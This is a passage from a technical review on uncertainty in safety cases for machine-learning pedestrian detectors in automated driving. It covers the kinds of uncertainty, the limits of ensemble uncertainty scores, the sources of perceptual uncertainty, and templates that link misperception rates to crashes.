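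Even with a clear view of a child, it is uncertain whether the child will step into the road, although a ball rolling out from behind a van would be a clue. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, from fundamental irreducibility, which is built into the underlying theory. Almost none of the uncertainty that matters to a pedestrian detector is fundamentally irreducible.

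### Things the model leaves out

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both concern things that the model includes. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) add a third kind, *ontological* uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. They identify epistemic uncertainty with known unknowns and ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns.

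Gansch and Adee illustrate the three kinds of uncertainty with a universe of two planets. An observer who only records where the planets appear can give probabilities for the next sighting. That uncertainty is aleatory, even though Newton's laws would predict the same orbits exactly. The probabilities are also slightly wrong because the observer has a limited number of sightings, and this error is epistemic and shrinks with every observation. Then the planets stray from their predicted paths because a third planet is pulling on them. This is ontological uncertainty, and the observer now needs a different model. As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee say that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. The observer's surprise helps to tell the two apart, though Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary is blurred.

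Their driving example is a camera system that can classify only cars and pedestrians. The developers expect 60% of the objects it encounters to be cars and 30% to be pedestrians, and reserve 10% for unknown objects. They estimate that the system overlooks 4.5% of cars and pedestrians, but 70% of unknown objects. On these figures, unknown objects make up about 63% of the objects it overlooks. The numbers are illustrative, and the probabilities given for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

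In the example, more observations can improve the estimates for cars and pedestrians, but unknown objects call for a wider study of the roads and new categories in the model. Developers can build only what they know into a vehicle, so Gansch and Adee doubt that backup sensors or runtime uncertainty estimates can do much about ontological uncertainty. They put more trust in observing vehicles after release.

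The detector has no category for a wheelchair user, but developers who reserve 10% for unknown objects expect it to meet something of the sort. The same uncertainty can therefore be ontological for the detector and epistemic for the people who built it. Burton and Herd similarly hold that nobody can manage ontological uncertainty from within the system's own perspective, and that resolving it takes an outside view with access to other knowledge. Engineers can provide that view for the detector, but they depend on reviewers, accident reports and experience on the road to learn what they themselves have missed.

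Statistical results do not show what a model's specification leaves out. Fauriat (2026) points out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that such omissions do not even widen the error bars.

### Randomness as a rate

The University of York guidance equates assurance deficits with epistemic uncertainty. On this view, the safety argument should express randomness as a rate. Nobody can predict which van hides a child who will step out, but the team can claim that the car hits such children no more often than a stated rate. The assurance deficit is what the team does not know about the true rate.

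Li and colleagues show how much can depend on that knowledge. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The two vary independently and follow normal distributions. The probability that the load exceeds the strength, causing the structure to fail, is 0.27%. This figure reflects randomness, but it also assumes that the engineers know all four numbers. If the standard deviation of the strength is really 12, the probability rises to about 0.9%. If it is 8, the probability falls to 0.04%. Engineers estimate such numbers from data, so Li and colleagues call models of aleatory uncertainty "inherently epistemic".

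The rate for the van is harder to establish because the event is rare. Suppose the team assumes that someone steps out in one of every 100,000 passes. If the fleet passes ten million parked vans a year, that makes 100 events a year. But if the team's only evidence is 50,000 passes in which nobody stepped out, the true rate could be as high as six in 100,000 at 95% confidence, or 600 events a year. The safety argument can include 100 random events and show that the cars brake in time for enough of them, but the possibility that there are 600 is an assurance deficit.

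A test of the detector would probably not reveal this problem. People who label images usually mark what they can see, so a completely hidden child does not count as a miss towards the 7% limit. The rate has to appear higher in the argument, in a claim about the whole vehicle, and it needs evidence from the street.

### "Irreducible" as an assertion

York's rule assumes that the team has correctly separated randomness from lack of knowledge. If that separation depends on the model, two teams with the same car and the same knowledge can list different deficits. A team that models the street through one camera may record a known rate and no deficit, while a team that also considers the lamp-post camera will notice that it does not know how many collisions the second view would prevent.

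A team can shorten its list of reducible errors by its choice of definition. ICLR Blogposts' review describes a dispute over the errors of a model that is too simple for its task. Some researchers count as aleatoric any error that the best model of the chosen type would still make with unlimited data. Suppose a small network would miss 5% of pedestrians however long it trained, and a larger one would miss 2%. On this definition, the small network's entire 5% is irreducible. On Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition, the difference of three percentage points is epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it. A team that uses the first definition can justify not training the larger network. By the same reasoning, it could treat the limits of its camera as randomness and never add a second sensor, or blame noise for errors that more night-time images would have corrected.

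Still, a team that decides not to buy a sensor does not always leave a gap in its safety argument. If it knows how often people step out from behind vans, and the car passes vans slowly enough to stop, it can support its claim of acceptable risk without the lamp-post camera. The claim does not require information about each van.

A safety argument that relies on uncertainty being "irreducible" needs to support that claim. Hawkins and colleagues note wide acceptance of the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A team that claims to have met this standard implies that no other sensor, speed or route could reasonably have reduced the risk further. It should therefore list the alternatives, estimate how much each would have helped, and explain why it rejected them. If it never looked into a second sensor, it can record a deficit in an asserted context. The team could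 also assess that deficit by installing lamp-post cameras on a few streets and counting the people that the car's own camera could not have seen.

### From three kinds to three assertions

The three kinds of uncertainty do not match the three types of assertion one to one. Any of them can lead to a weakness in any type, as these examples for the pedestrian detector show:

| | Asserted context | Asserted solution | Asserted inference |
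|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleatoric** | The team treats people behind vans as unknowable, but a second sensor could detect them | 50,000 passes are too few to establish how often people step out | The argument treats misses by two sensors as independent, but fog causes both |
| **Epistemic** | The team does not know how many pedestrians on its routes are partly hidden | The test set has too few people with hidden legs | The team has not checked whether limits on single images are enough for sequences |
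| **Ontological** | The description of the operational design domain omits wheelchair users | The test set contains no wheelchair users, so the miss rate ignores them | The argument covers every listed hazard, but the list is incomplete |

Ontological uncertainty does the most damage when it affects the argument's context, because the hazard list and the description of the domain determine what the team tests and argues about. Epistemic uncertainty is easiest to handle in an asserted solution, where more data may close the gap.

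Every entry in the aleatoric row is a gap in knowledge about something random, which supports York's view that deficits are epistemic. Similarly, the wheelchair users in the ontological row stopped being an unknown unknown for the team as soon as someone wrote them down. Gansch and Adee want the safety case to show that developers have properly addressed ontological uncertainty. Because a team cannot list what it has not thought of, it can instead record how it searched: who reviewed the hazard list, which accident reports they read, and how the vehicles will report unfamiliar objects after release.

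## Whether neural networks can separate the two kinds

Developers can make a neural network output two uncertainty scores with each prediction, one labelled aleatoric and the other epistemic. If the labels were accurate, the epistemic score would be very useful for finding assurance deficits. High scores on images of wheelchair users would show that the training data contain too few such images, and low scores on all inputs would suggest that the team had collected enough data. The evidence for using high scores to find gaps in the data is much better than the evidence for using low scores to conclude that the data are sufficient.

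### How the scores are calculated

Both scores usually require several predictions for the same input. The standard method is an *ensemble*, in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, usually five to ten times because training takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. For the pedestrian detector, each run gives a probability that the image shows a pedestrian. Developers use the spread of these probabilities as a proxy for uncertainty about which model is right.

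The most common formula uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. If *Y* is the answer and *θ* is the model, then:

*H*(*Y*) = E[*H*(*Y* | *θ*)] + *I*(*Y*; *θ*)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy of a single model's prediction, used as the aleatoric score. The second is the *mutual information* between the answer and the model, used as the epistemic score. It measures how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we knew which model was right.

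An ensemble approximates these quantities with simple averages. The total is the entropy of the members' average prediction, the aleatoric score is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic score is the difference. Here are three cases for an ensemble of two, with uncertainty in bits:

| Probability of a pedestrian, member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
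| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in each of the first two cases, but the members disagree only in the first. If a pedestrian is standing in the road in the third case, both members are confidently wrong, and the epistemic score is almost zero because they are wrong in the same way.

For a numerical prediction, such as the distance to a pedestrian, developers use variance instead:

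total variance = average of the members' predicted variances + variance of the members' predicted means

If one member of a two-network ensemble predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away and the other predicts 30, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the aleatoric part of the variance is 4 square metres and the epistemic part is 25. If both predict 30 metres and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the epistemic part is zero even though both predictions are wrong by 10 metres.

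### Disagreement and ignorance

Mutual information measures conflict between predictions, and a learner can be ignorant without much conflict. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compared two states of belief about the probability that an input belongs to a class. A learner that has seen no data might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, which gives an epistemic score of 0.28 bits. A learner that has ruled out everything except 0 and 1, and considers those two equally likely, gets the maximum score of 1 bit, although it has learned far more.

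Some researchers accept the second result and others reject it. ICLR Blogposts' review uses the same example to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. The learner with two options left has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to minimal if it means the number of models that remain plausible. A third definition uses the density of training data around the input, so it can't be applied until that density is specified. A safety case that reports low epistemic uncertainty therefore has to state which formula it used.

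The aleatoric score is also unreliable when knowledge is limited, because it averages over models that may be wrong. The learner with no data cannot know how random the outcome is, but the formula gives it an aleatoric score of 0.72 bits. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard data sets. The randomness in the data stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric score started high and fell as the training set grew.

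They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. An ensemble raised both the aleatoric and epistemic scores. The Laplace approximation, which builds its spread of predictions around a single trained network, raised almost only the epistemic score. Its total uncertainty was about five times the ensemble's. An engineer would have drawn different conclusions about the same polygons depending on the method.

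*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* lists four quantities that researchers have called "aleatoric": the entropy that would remain after infinite data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can be equal in special cases but generally differ. On this account, the two scores only estimate how much uncertainty more data would leave and how much it would remove. The estimates can be poor when data are scarce, which is when a safety team most needs them.

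### Scores that rise and fall together

If the aleatoric and epistemic scores measured different things, many images would rank high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and CIFAR-10, a smaller one with ten. They measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

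Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is legitimate. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a network has fewer examples to learn from and should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this rarity could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

The researchers reduced the correlation to 0.15 by combining two methods. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, and epistemic uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. This distance was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about an image, as an epistemic score should be. The Mahalanobis method also detected artificially corrupted images best, but it was the only method the researchers had trained on corruptions of the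 same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

### Errors that every member shares

A high correlation makes the two scores hard to tell apart, but an error shared by the whole ensemble is more dangerous, because neither score need reveal it. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + variance of the prediction + bias²

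The variance is how much the prediction would change if developers repeated the training with new data and new starting weights. The bias is the difference between the average of those predictions and the correct value. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, point out that an ensemble trained on a single data set captures only the variation due to the training procedure, such as the random starting weights. Its epistemic score leaves out both how the predictions would differ with another sample of pedestrians and the bias, which nobody can calculate without knowing the correct value.

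Bias can end up in the aleatoric score instead. Suppose a network is too simple to use the cue that distinguishes pedestrians at 15 metres from those at 25 metres, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. It learns to predict 20 metres with a variance of 25. Every other member of the ensemble learns the same, so the epistemic score is zero and the whole error is attributed to randomness in the street. A better network would remove the error, but the team would conclude that improving the network could not help.

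Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data from a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with few data points. They trained ensembles on 50, 100 and 500 points. In that region, the networks failed to follow the oscillations and treated their errors as noise. With more data, the epistemic score fell, but the predictions there remained badly wrong. Seven other methods gave results consistent with these. The experiment contradicts the common advice to trust the aleatoric score once the epistemic score is low.

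The members of a pedestrian-detection ensemble usually have the same architecture, training images and labelling rules. If the images contain few people with hidden legs, every member may learn to rely on visible legs and miss the same people. Training more members the same way would not reveal this shared error.

Researchers cannot check how accurate the scores are on ordinary data because they cannot determine the true epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore built data sets for which they could calculate it. They kept the inputs from 13 real data tables and replaced the outputs with values from randomly generated functions plus known noise. Because they knew how they had generated the functions, they could work out which ones remained plausible given the training data. Combining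 the 13 tables with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks, on which they tested 17 methods.

They defined the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction as its expected extra error across all the functions that remain plausible. For squared error, this is:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible values + (prediction − mean of the plausible values)²

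Suppose the plausible distances to a pedestrian have a mean of 20 metres and a variance of 4, and a network predicts 23 metres. The true epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 9 = 13. A method that captures only the variance would report 4.

The rank correlation between the epistemic scores and the true values ranged from 0.16 for the worst method to 0.69 for the best. Aleatoric scores had higher correlations, from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method's epistemic score followed the variance of the plausible values more closely than the full quantity, so it largely missed the predictor's bias. The scores were only weakly related to how far each prediction was from the function that generated the data. This is the most worrying result for a safety argument because the car's behaviour depends on the actual error.

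Wizgall and colleagues found less entanglement between aleatoric and epistemic scores than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. The true noise and the true variance of the plausible values had an average correlation of 0.42, so accurate scores should also be correlated. For most methods, the correlation between the two scores was within about 0.15 of the true correlation. But the methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate, so a team cannot validate an epistemic score by showing that it differs from the aleatoric score.

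A team also cannot validate an epistemic score simply by showing that it detects unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their epistemic scores were higher for reds. When they included all the wines, the methods that detected red wine best were largely those that had done best against the true values. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, this agreement disappeared, and the two best methods from the main benchmark did little better than chance.

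All these tasks involved predicting numbers from tables, so the exact correlations may not apply to a camera-based detector. Its uncertainty estimates would probably still omit bias, since an ensemble of image classifiers has no more access to the correct answer than one trained on tables.

### Training the scores separately

Some researchers have responded by giving each score its own source. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues did this in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) for models that classify text by first predicting simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five different output modules, or "heads", predict each concept, and the epistemic score measures how much they disagree. Another head, trained on human annotations, provides the aleatoric score by predicting how much people will disagree about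 the text.

On restaurant reviews, this aleatoric score had a rank correlation of up to 0.785 with how often annotators had answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best conventional method. The epistemic score was less successful, with correlations with the model's errors of about 0.3 on the reviews and about 0.1 on a data set of 28 emotions. The aleatoric score also did poorly on the emotion data, with a correlation of about 0.2.

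A related design trains both scores directly. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, trained one set of parameters to predict the size of the model's errors and a separate set to predict ambiguity. On five text benchmarks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of this improvement came from a penalty on correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, still far below that of the standard methods.

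Separate scores help in deciding what to do with a difficult case. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 500 questions into four groups: accept the answer if both scores are low, collect more data if only the epistemic score is high, ask a person if only the aleatoric score is high, and abstain if both are high. A conventional method put 79% of the questions into the "accept" and "abstain" groups, because its scores rose and fell together. The new method spread the questions almost evenly across the four groups. However, the model answered only 76% of the questions in the "accept" group correctly.

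These results show that developers can separate the two scores if they have something separate to train each one on. For a pedestrian detector, they would need several people to label each image. The score trained on errors would also depend on which errors the labelled images reveal. If those images include no wheelchair users, the epistemic score may not be high when one appears on the road.

### What a safety argument can claim

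Several uses of the scores do not require them to be cleanly separated. The simplest is ranking images by uncertainty. A team can claim that the detector's misses are concentrated among images with high uncertainty, and check this by counting misses on labelled images. Total uncertainty is often enough for this. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods picked out wrong predictions about as well as an ordinary network's confidence did.

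The team still has to test the ranking in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. On ImageNet, the scores remained almost as good at picking out errors when image corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell.

*Referral* uses the ranking to decide when the detector's output needs a second check. A hospital can send an uncertain scan to a doctor, but a car four seconds from a collision has no time to consult anyone. It can slow down and save the image for later review. As with any warning from the detector, the safety argument then needs the share of misses that trigger a referral, and how often the car slows down unnecessarily. A review in ICLR Blogposts describes methods that check both distance from the training data and the classifier's uncertainty, and reject a prediction if either check fails. Each check can be useful whether or not it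 is labelled epistemic.

The epistemic score also has a good record in data collection. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which models learned more from new training examples chosen by mutual information than from those chosen by total entropy, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. The proposed explanation is that mutual information better reflects how much the model will learn from the next example. Mistakes here are tolerable in a safety argument, because a poor choice of images mainly wastes labelling effort and the team will test the resulting detector anyway.

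A high epistemic score can therefore help a team find a deficit. If one network gives a wheelchair user a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, at least one is badly wrong, and the team has a reason to collect more images. A low score is much weaker evidence because the networks may agree on a mistake. The team can even lower the score just by making the networks more alike. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave all five heads in their text model the same dropout setting, the correlation between disagreement and errors fell from 0.287 to 0.198.

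Suppose an ensemble's members agree closely on 9,000 pedestrians in a test and miss 90 of them, a rate of 1%. All 90 are among the 300 whose legs are hidden. In a town where hidden legs are three times as common, the same ensemble would miss 270 people out of 9,000, or 3%. The members would agree as closely as before, so the epistemic score would not rise even though the miss rate had tripled.

If a safety case cites low epistemic scores as proof that the detector has learned enough, it therefore has a deficit in an asserted solution:

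| | Low epistemic scores |
|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted solution: close agreement between the networks shows that the training data are sufficient for the operational design domain |
| Missing knowledge | How often all the networks make the same mistake |
| Possible counter-evidence | A group of pedestrians whom every network misses, with low epistemic scores |
| Response | Measure misses separately for each known group; add a sensor that does not depend on the same training data |
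| What would close it | Acceptable miss rates for the known groups; nothing known for groups that nobody has identified |

The team can assess this deficit for pedestrians whose legs are hidden by collecting labelled images and counting how many the networks miss while agreeing with one another. For kinds of pedestrian that nobody has thought to test, the team can only record the deficit, and low scores from the ensemble are not evidence that it is small.

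## Uncertainty sorted by where it enters a perception component

A team that sees a high epistemic score may collect more images when the problem is a low-resolution camera, careless labelling or a vague definition of "pedestrian". Some researchers therefore classify uncertainty by where it enters a perception component. These categories correspond more closely to the parts of a system that engineers can inspect and change.

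### The perception triangle

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) sorts uncertainty by where it enters a perception component. It starts from a *perception triangle*, whose corners are a real-world situation, the data that sensors record from it, and a concept such as "pedestrian". The concept includes the attributes that matter for driving, such as position, movement and activity. Perception links the situation to the concept through a sensory channel, which turns the situation into data, and an algorithm, which interprets the data.

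Suppose a man is standing at the kerb and the detector classifies him as walking slowly. The camera may have recorded too little, or the network may have misclassified a good image. Czarnecki and Salay define *perceptual uncertainty* as the limited knowledge that perception gives of the true state of the world. Engineers can express it as a probability for each possible state, such as 70% for standing and 30% for walking. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same term for the gap between the true and the perceived value. A lucky guess has no perceptual uncertainty by this second definition, but it can have a great deal by the first.

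Czarnecki and Salay prefer uncertainty to accuracy as a measure of performance, following measurement science. Accuracy means closeness to the true value, which people generally cannot know. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international reference, therefore treats accuracy as a qualitative idea. People can, however, estimate the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. They correct any systematic error they find, but must then allow for uncertainty in the correction. For example, if the detector places pedestrians 1 metre too far away on average, the team can subtract 1 metre from its estimates. But if the team measured the error only in dry weather, the correction may be wrong in rain.

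Accuracy on a test set measures only how well the detector agrees with the labels on those images. Czarnecki and Salay treat it as one piece of evidence about uncertainty on the road, to consider alongside the quality and representativeness of the test set.

The analogy with measurement works better for quantities such as distance, which the *Guide* covers, than for categories with no natural order, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that the *Guide* has no method for such categories, and propose using class probabilities as the counterpart of a distribution over values.

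### Seven factors

Czarnecki and Salay draw one triangle for development and another for operation, and identify seven factors that contribute to perceptual uncertainty:

- *Concept:* people may disagree about who counts as a pedestrian, for example a cyclist who has stopped and put both feet on the ground. Expert reviews and statistics on disagreement between labellers can reveal this. A vague concept affects both scenario coverage and labelling.
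- *Scenario coverage:* the development images may include too few wheelchair users. Developers can label extra attributes and count how often each occurs, but they need field testing to discover situations that nobody thought of. Poor coverage increases model uncertainty.
- *Situation:* distance, darkness or a parked van may leave little of a person visible. Developers can measure distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter, and test how each affects detection. Hard situations increase perceptual uncertainty directly and make labelling harder.
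- *Sensor:* the camera may have low resolution, a noisy signal or a poor position on the car. Sensitivity studies can show how much each property matters. Like a hard situation, a poor sensor affects both the output and the labelling.
- *Labelling:* labellers may overlook someone or disagree about what they see. Developers can measure this by giving several people the same image. Errors reach the model through training.
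- *Model:* nobody knows exactly what the network has learned. Runtime confidence estimates give some indication, and a low-confidence detection may point to a weakness that developers should diagnose.
- *Operational domain:* the car may encounter scenes that training did not reflect, or its camera may have slipped out of alignment. One measure is how often novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, raises an alarm.

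These influences form chains. A vague concept can lead developers to leave wheelchair users out of the training images, which makes the network's predictions about them uncertain. This uncertainty appears in the model but comes from the definition, so retraining the network on the same images would not help.

Situation and sensor are particularly hard to separate. For a simple camera, a person's height in the image is:

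height in pixels = focal length in pixels × height in metres ÷ distance in metres

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 42 pixels high at 40 metres and 21 pixels high at 80 metres. Doubling the camera's resolution would restore the 42 pixels at 80 metres, so the loss of detail can be attributed to either the distance or the camera. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) handles such cases by sorting the sources of perception problems into the perceiving system, the environment and the target. It treats problems such as glare as interactions between these, since glare requires both a low sun and a camera pointing towards it.

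### Three classes for estimating uncertainty

Kläs and Vollmer, in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018), proposed a shorter scheme, which Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, explains in more detail. Its three classes form layers, like an onion:

- *Model fit* is the inherent uncertainty of the learned model, which developers estimate from its errors.
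- *Data quality* is the additional uncertainty from inputs obtained in poor conditions, such as dark or blurred images.
- *Scope compliance* concerns the chance that someone is using the model outside the setting for which developers built and tested it.

Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in good images and 5% across a representative test set that includes rain and darkness. Model fit accounts for two percentage points and data quality for the other three. If the car also has a 1% chance of being outside its scope, and the team assumes the detector always fails there, the total miss rate is about 6%.

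This makes the classes useful for calculation. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) uses an "uncertainty wrapper" around the model to combine separate estimates for input quality and scope. But the class of an uncertainty does not determine how to reduce it. Training on more rainy images might reduce the three points for data quality, even though the rain on the road stays the same.

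The two schemes line up only partly:

| Czarnecki and Salay | Closest class in Kläs and Vollmer | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | None | The three classes assume that the correct answer is defined |
| Scenario coverage | Model fit or scope compliance | Too little training data worsens model fit; Kläs discusses unrepresentative test data under scope |
| Situation | Data quality | A child hidden behind a van in a perfect image is an irreducible error, which Kläs places under model fit |
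| Sensor | Data quality | A camera that differs from the one used in development belongs to the operational domain for Czarnecki and Salay |
| Labelling | None | Data quality concerns inputs in use, not labels in development |
| Model | Model fit | Little disagreement |
| Operational domain | Scope compliance | A wheelchair user missing from the training data can still be within the intended scope |

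Kläs's scope compliance category also includes *concept drift*, a change over time in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. In 2017, for example, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs. Czarnecki and Salay have no separate factor for such changes.

The biggest difference is in concept and labelling. A team that uses only the three classes could estimate all of them carefully and still define "pedestrian" to cover the wrong people, or test against wrong labels.

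### From misperceptions to crashes

Czarnecki and Salay left the argument structures and evidence for a safety case as future work. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, took up part of that task with a template that connects a detector's error rates to crashes. For each hazardous scenario, they multiply three numbers:

chance of a crash = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

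Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs within that scenario, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. The misperception rate is then broken down by *perception-only conditions*, such as weather or crowding, which affect what the detector perceives but do not restrict how the car drives.

Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a detector that uses laser measurements. The car's tracking software forgets an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames could then cause a crash. A dangerous sequence therefore has at least 14 misses, in an approach of up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues tested the detector in two conditions:

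| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Weighted by how often each condition occurs, this gives at most about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but contribute almost 90% of the risk. The detector missed fewer cars in them, so the high figure comes from testing only 67 frames. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the 0.2% would have fallen to about 0.0003%. The template thus shows where more testing would most strengthen the argument.

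The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars. If one stopped car in 1,000 is a car the detector never recognises, the chance of a dangerous sequence is at least 0.1%, ten times the calculated total. Such cars would hardly affect the measured miss rate.

The template also leaves several of the seven factors to other parts of the safety case. It handles situations through the perception-only conditions, but a separate argument has to show that the test data are adequate. Salay and colleagues used confidence intervals for some claims and left a systematic treatment of confidence for later.

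*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extended the analysis of error sequences. Its method starts from dangerous behaviour by the vehicle and works back to the patterns of component errors that could cause it. For the pedestrian detector, the resulting requirement might limit how long it can go without detecting a pedestrian the vehicle is approaching. Such a limit relates more directly to the danger than a 7% limit on misses in single images. Developers can use the results of the analysis as evidence in a safety case.

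### Driving rules that allow for uncertainty

The survey *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how errors in perception can spread into planning and control. Engineers can reduce these errors, and they can also make a car drive more cautiously when perception is uncertain.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules for calculating safe distances that assumes perfect perception. In *PURSS* (2020), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues removed this assumption by replacing the single perceived state of the world with an *imprecise world model*, a set of states that should contain the true one with a stated confidence. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, an action counts as safe only if it is safe in every state in the set.

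Suppose a car needs 15 metres to stop, and the detector places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The car could continue briefly on that estimate. But if credible distances range from 14 to 26 metres, the car has to brake at once.

The set can also contain several kinds of object. Czarnecki's slide presentation *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* sets a much stricter requirement for recognising that something blocks the lane (an example risk level of one in a billion) than for recognising what it is (one in 10,000). A vague concept then matters less, because the car can brake for an obstruction without deciding whether it is a pedestrian.

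These rules protect people only if the set contains the true state as often as the developers claim. They do not help someone the detector misses entirely, unless the set includes the possibility of an undetected person. In the same presentation, Czarnecki concluded that developers could not yet assure machine learning to the level needed for collision avoidance, but saw it as useful for reducing risk earlier.

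Other researchers have combined perception and driving rules in different ways. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the car needs more space than it has kept. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2026) addresses the lack of finite-sample guarantees in earlier uncertainty-aware perception.

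### Measuring conditions separately

Recent work has focused on finding the conditions in which a detector performs badly. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the Waterloo template to a camera-based car detector. They used software to group driving images into ten sets of conditions and excluded two in which the detector was unreliable.

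The calculated misperception rate in the remaining conditions was 23%. This rate is for single frames, but the template requires the rate of dangerous sequences. With 55 independent frames, as in the Waterloo example, a 23% miss rate would produce 14 or more misses in about 40% of approaches. Even if 23% were the rate of dangerous sequences, it would allow a crash in almost a quarter of approaches to a stopped car. The study demonstrates a way to find and describe conditions, but its results show that excluding the worst ones may not make a detector safe.

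*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps separate evidence for each combination of weather and time of day. The detector missed 35% of people overall, with a 95% confidence interval less than two percentage points wide. It missed 157 of 375 people (42%) on rainy nights and 17 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure doesn't show these higher miss rates or how few people the fog result is based on.

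Dividing the data makes such gaps visible but leaves fewer people in each group. The rainy-night group also combines near and distant pedestrians. Splitting the 375 people equally among five distance ranges would leave only 75 in each. The method also depends on identifying the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog group, estimated performance in fog improved even though the detector had not changed.

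*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes reporting test results together with the conditions that the test covers poorly. In one trial, only two of 1,000 street images showed night scenes, so the results provided almost no evidence about performance at night. Hüger also selected 200 images that combined conditions presumed to be risky, and 98.5% of them contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34% of images in a random sample.

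Most of that improvement follows from the selection itself. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any risky condition, so a random sample would rarely score much above 37%. The selection also depended on the detector, because the tag for small or distant pedestrians used its detections. If the detector overlooks a distant person, the image may never receive the tag. Hüger warns that the tags can share the detector's failures. The detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample but 87.3% in the selected sample, which was supposed to be harder.

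### Which assertion each factor weakens

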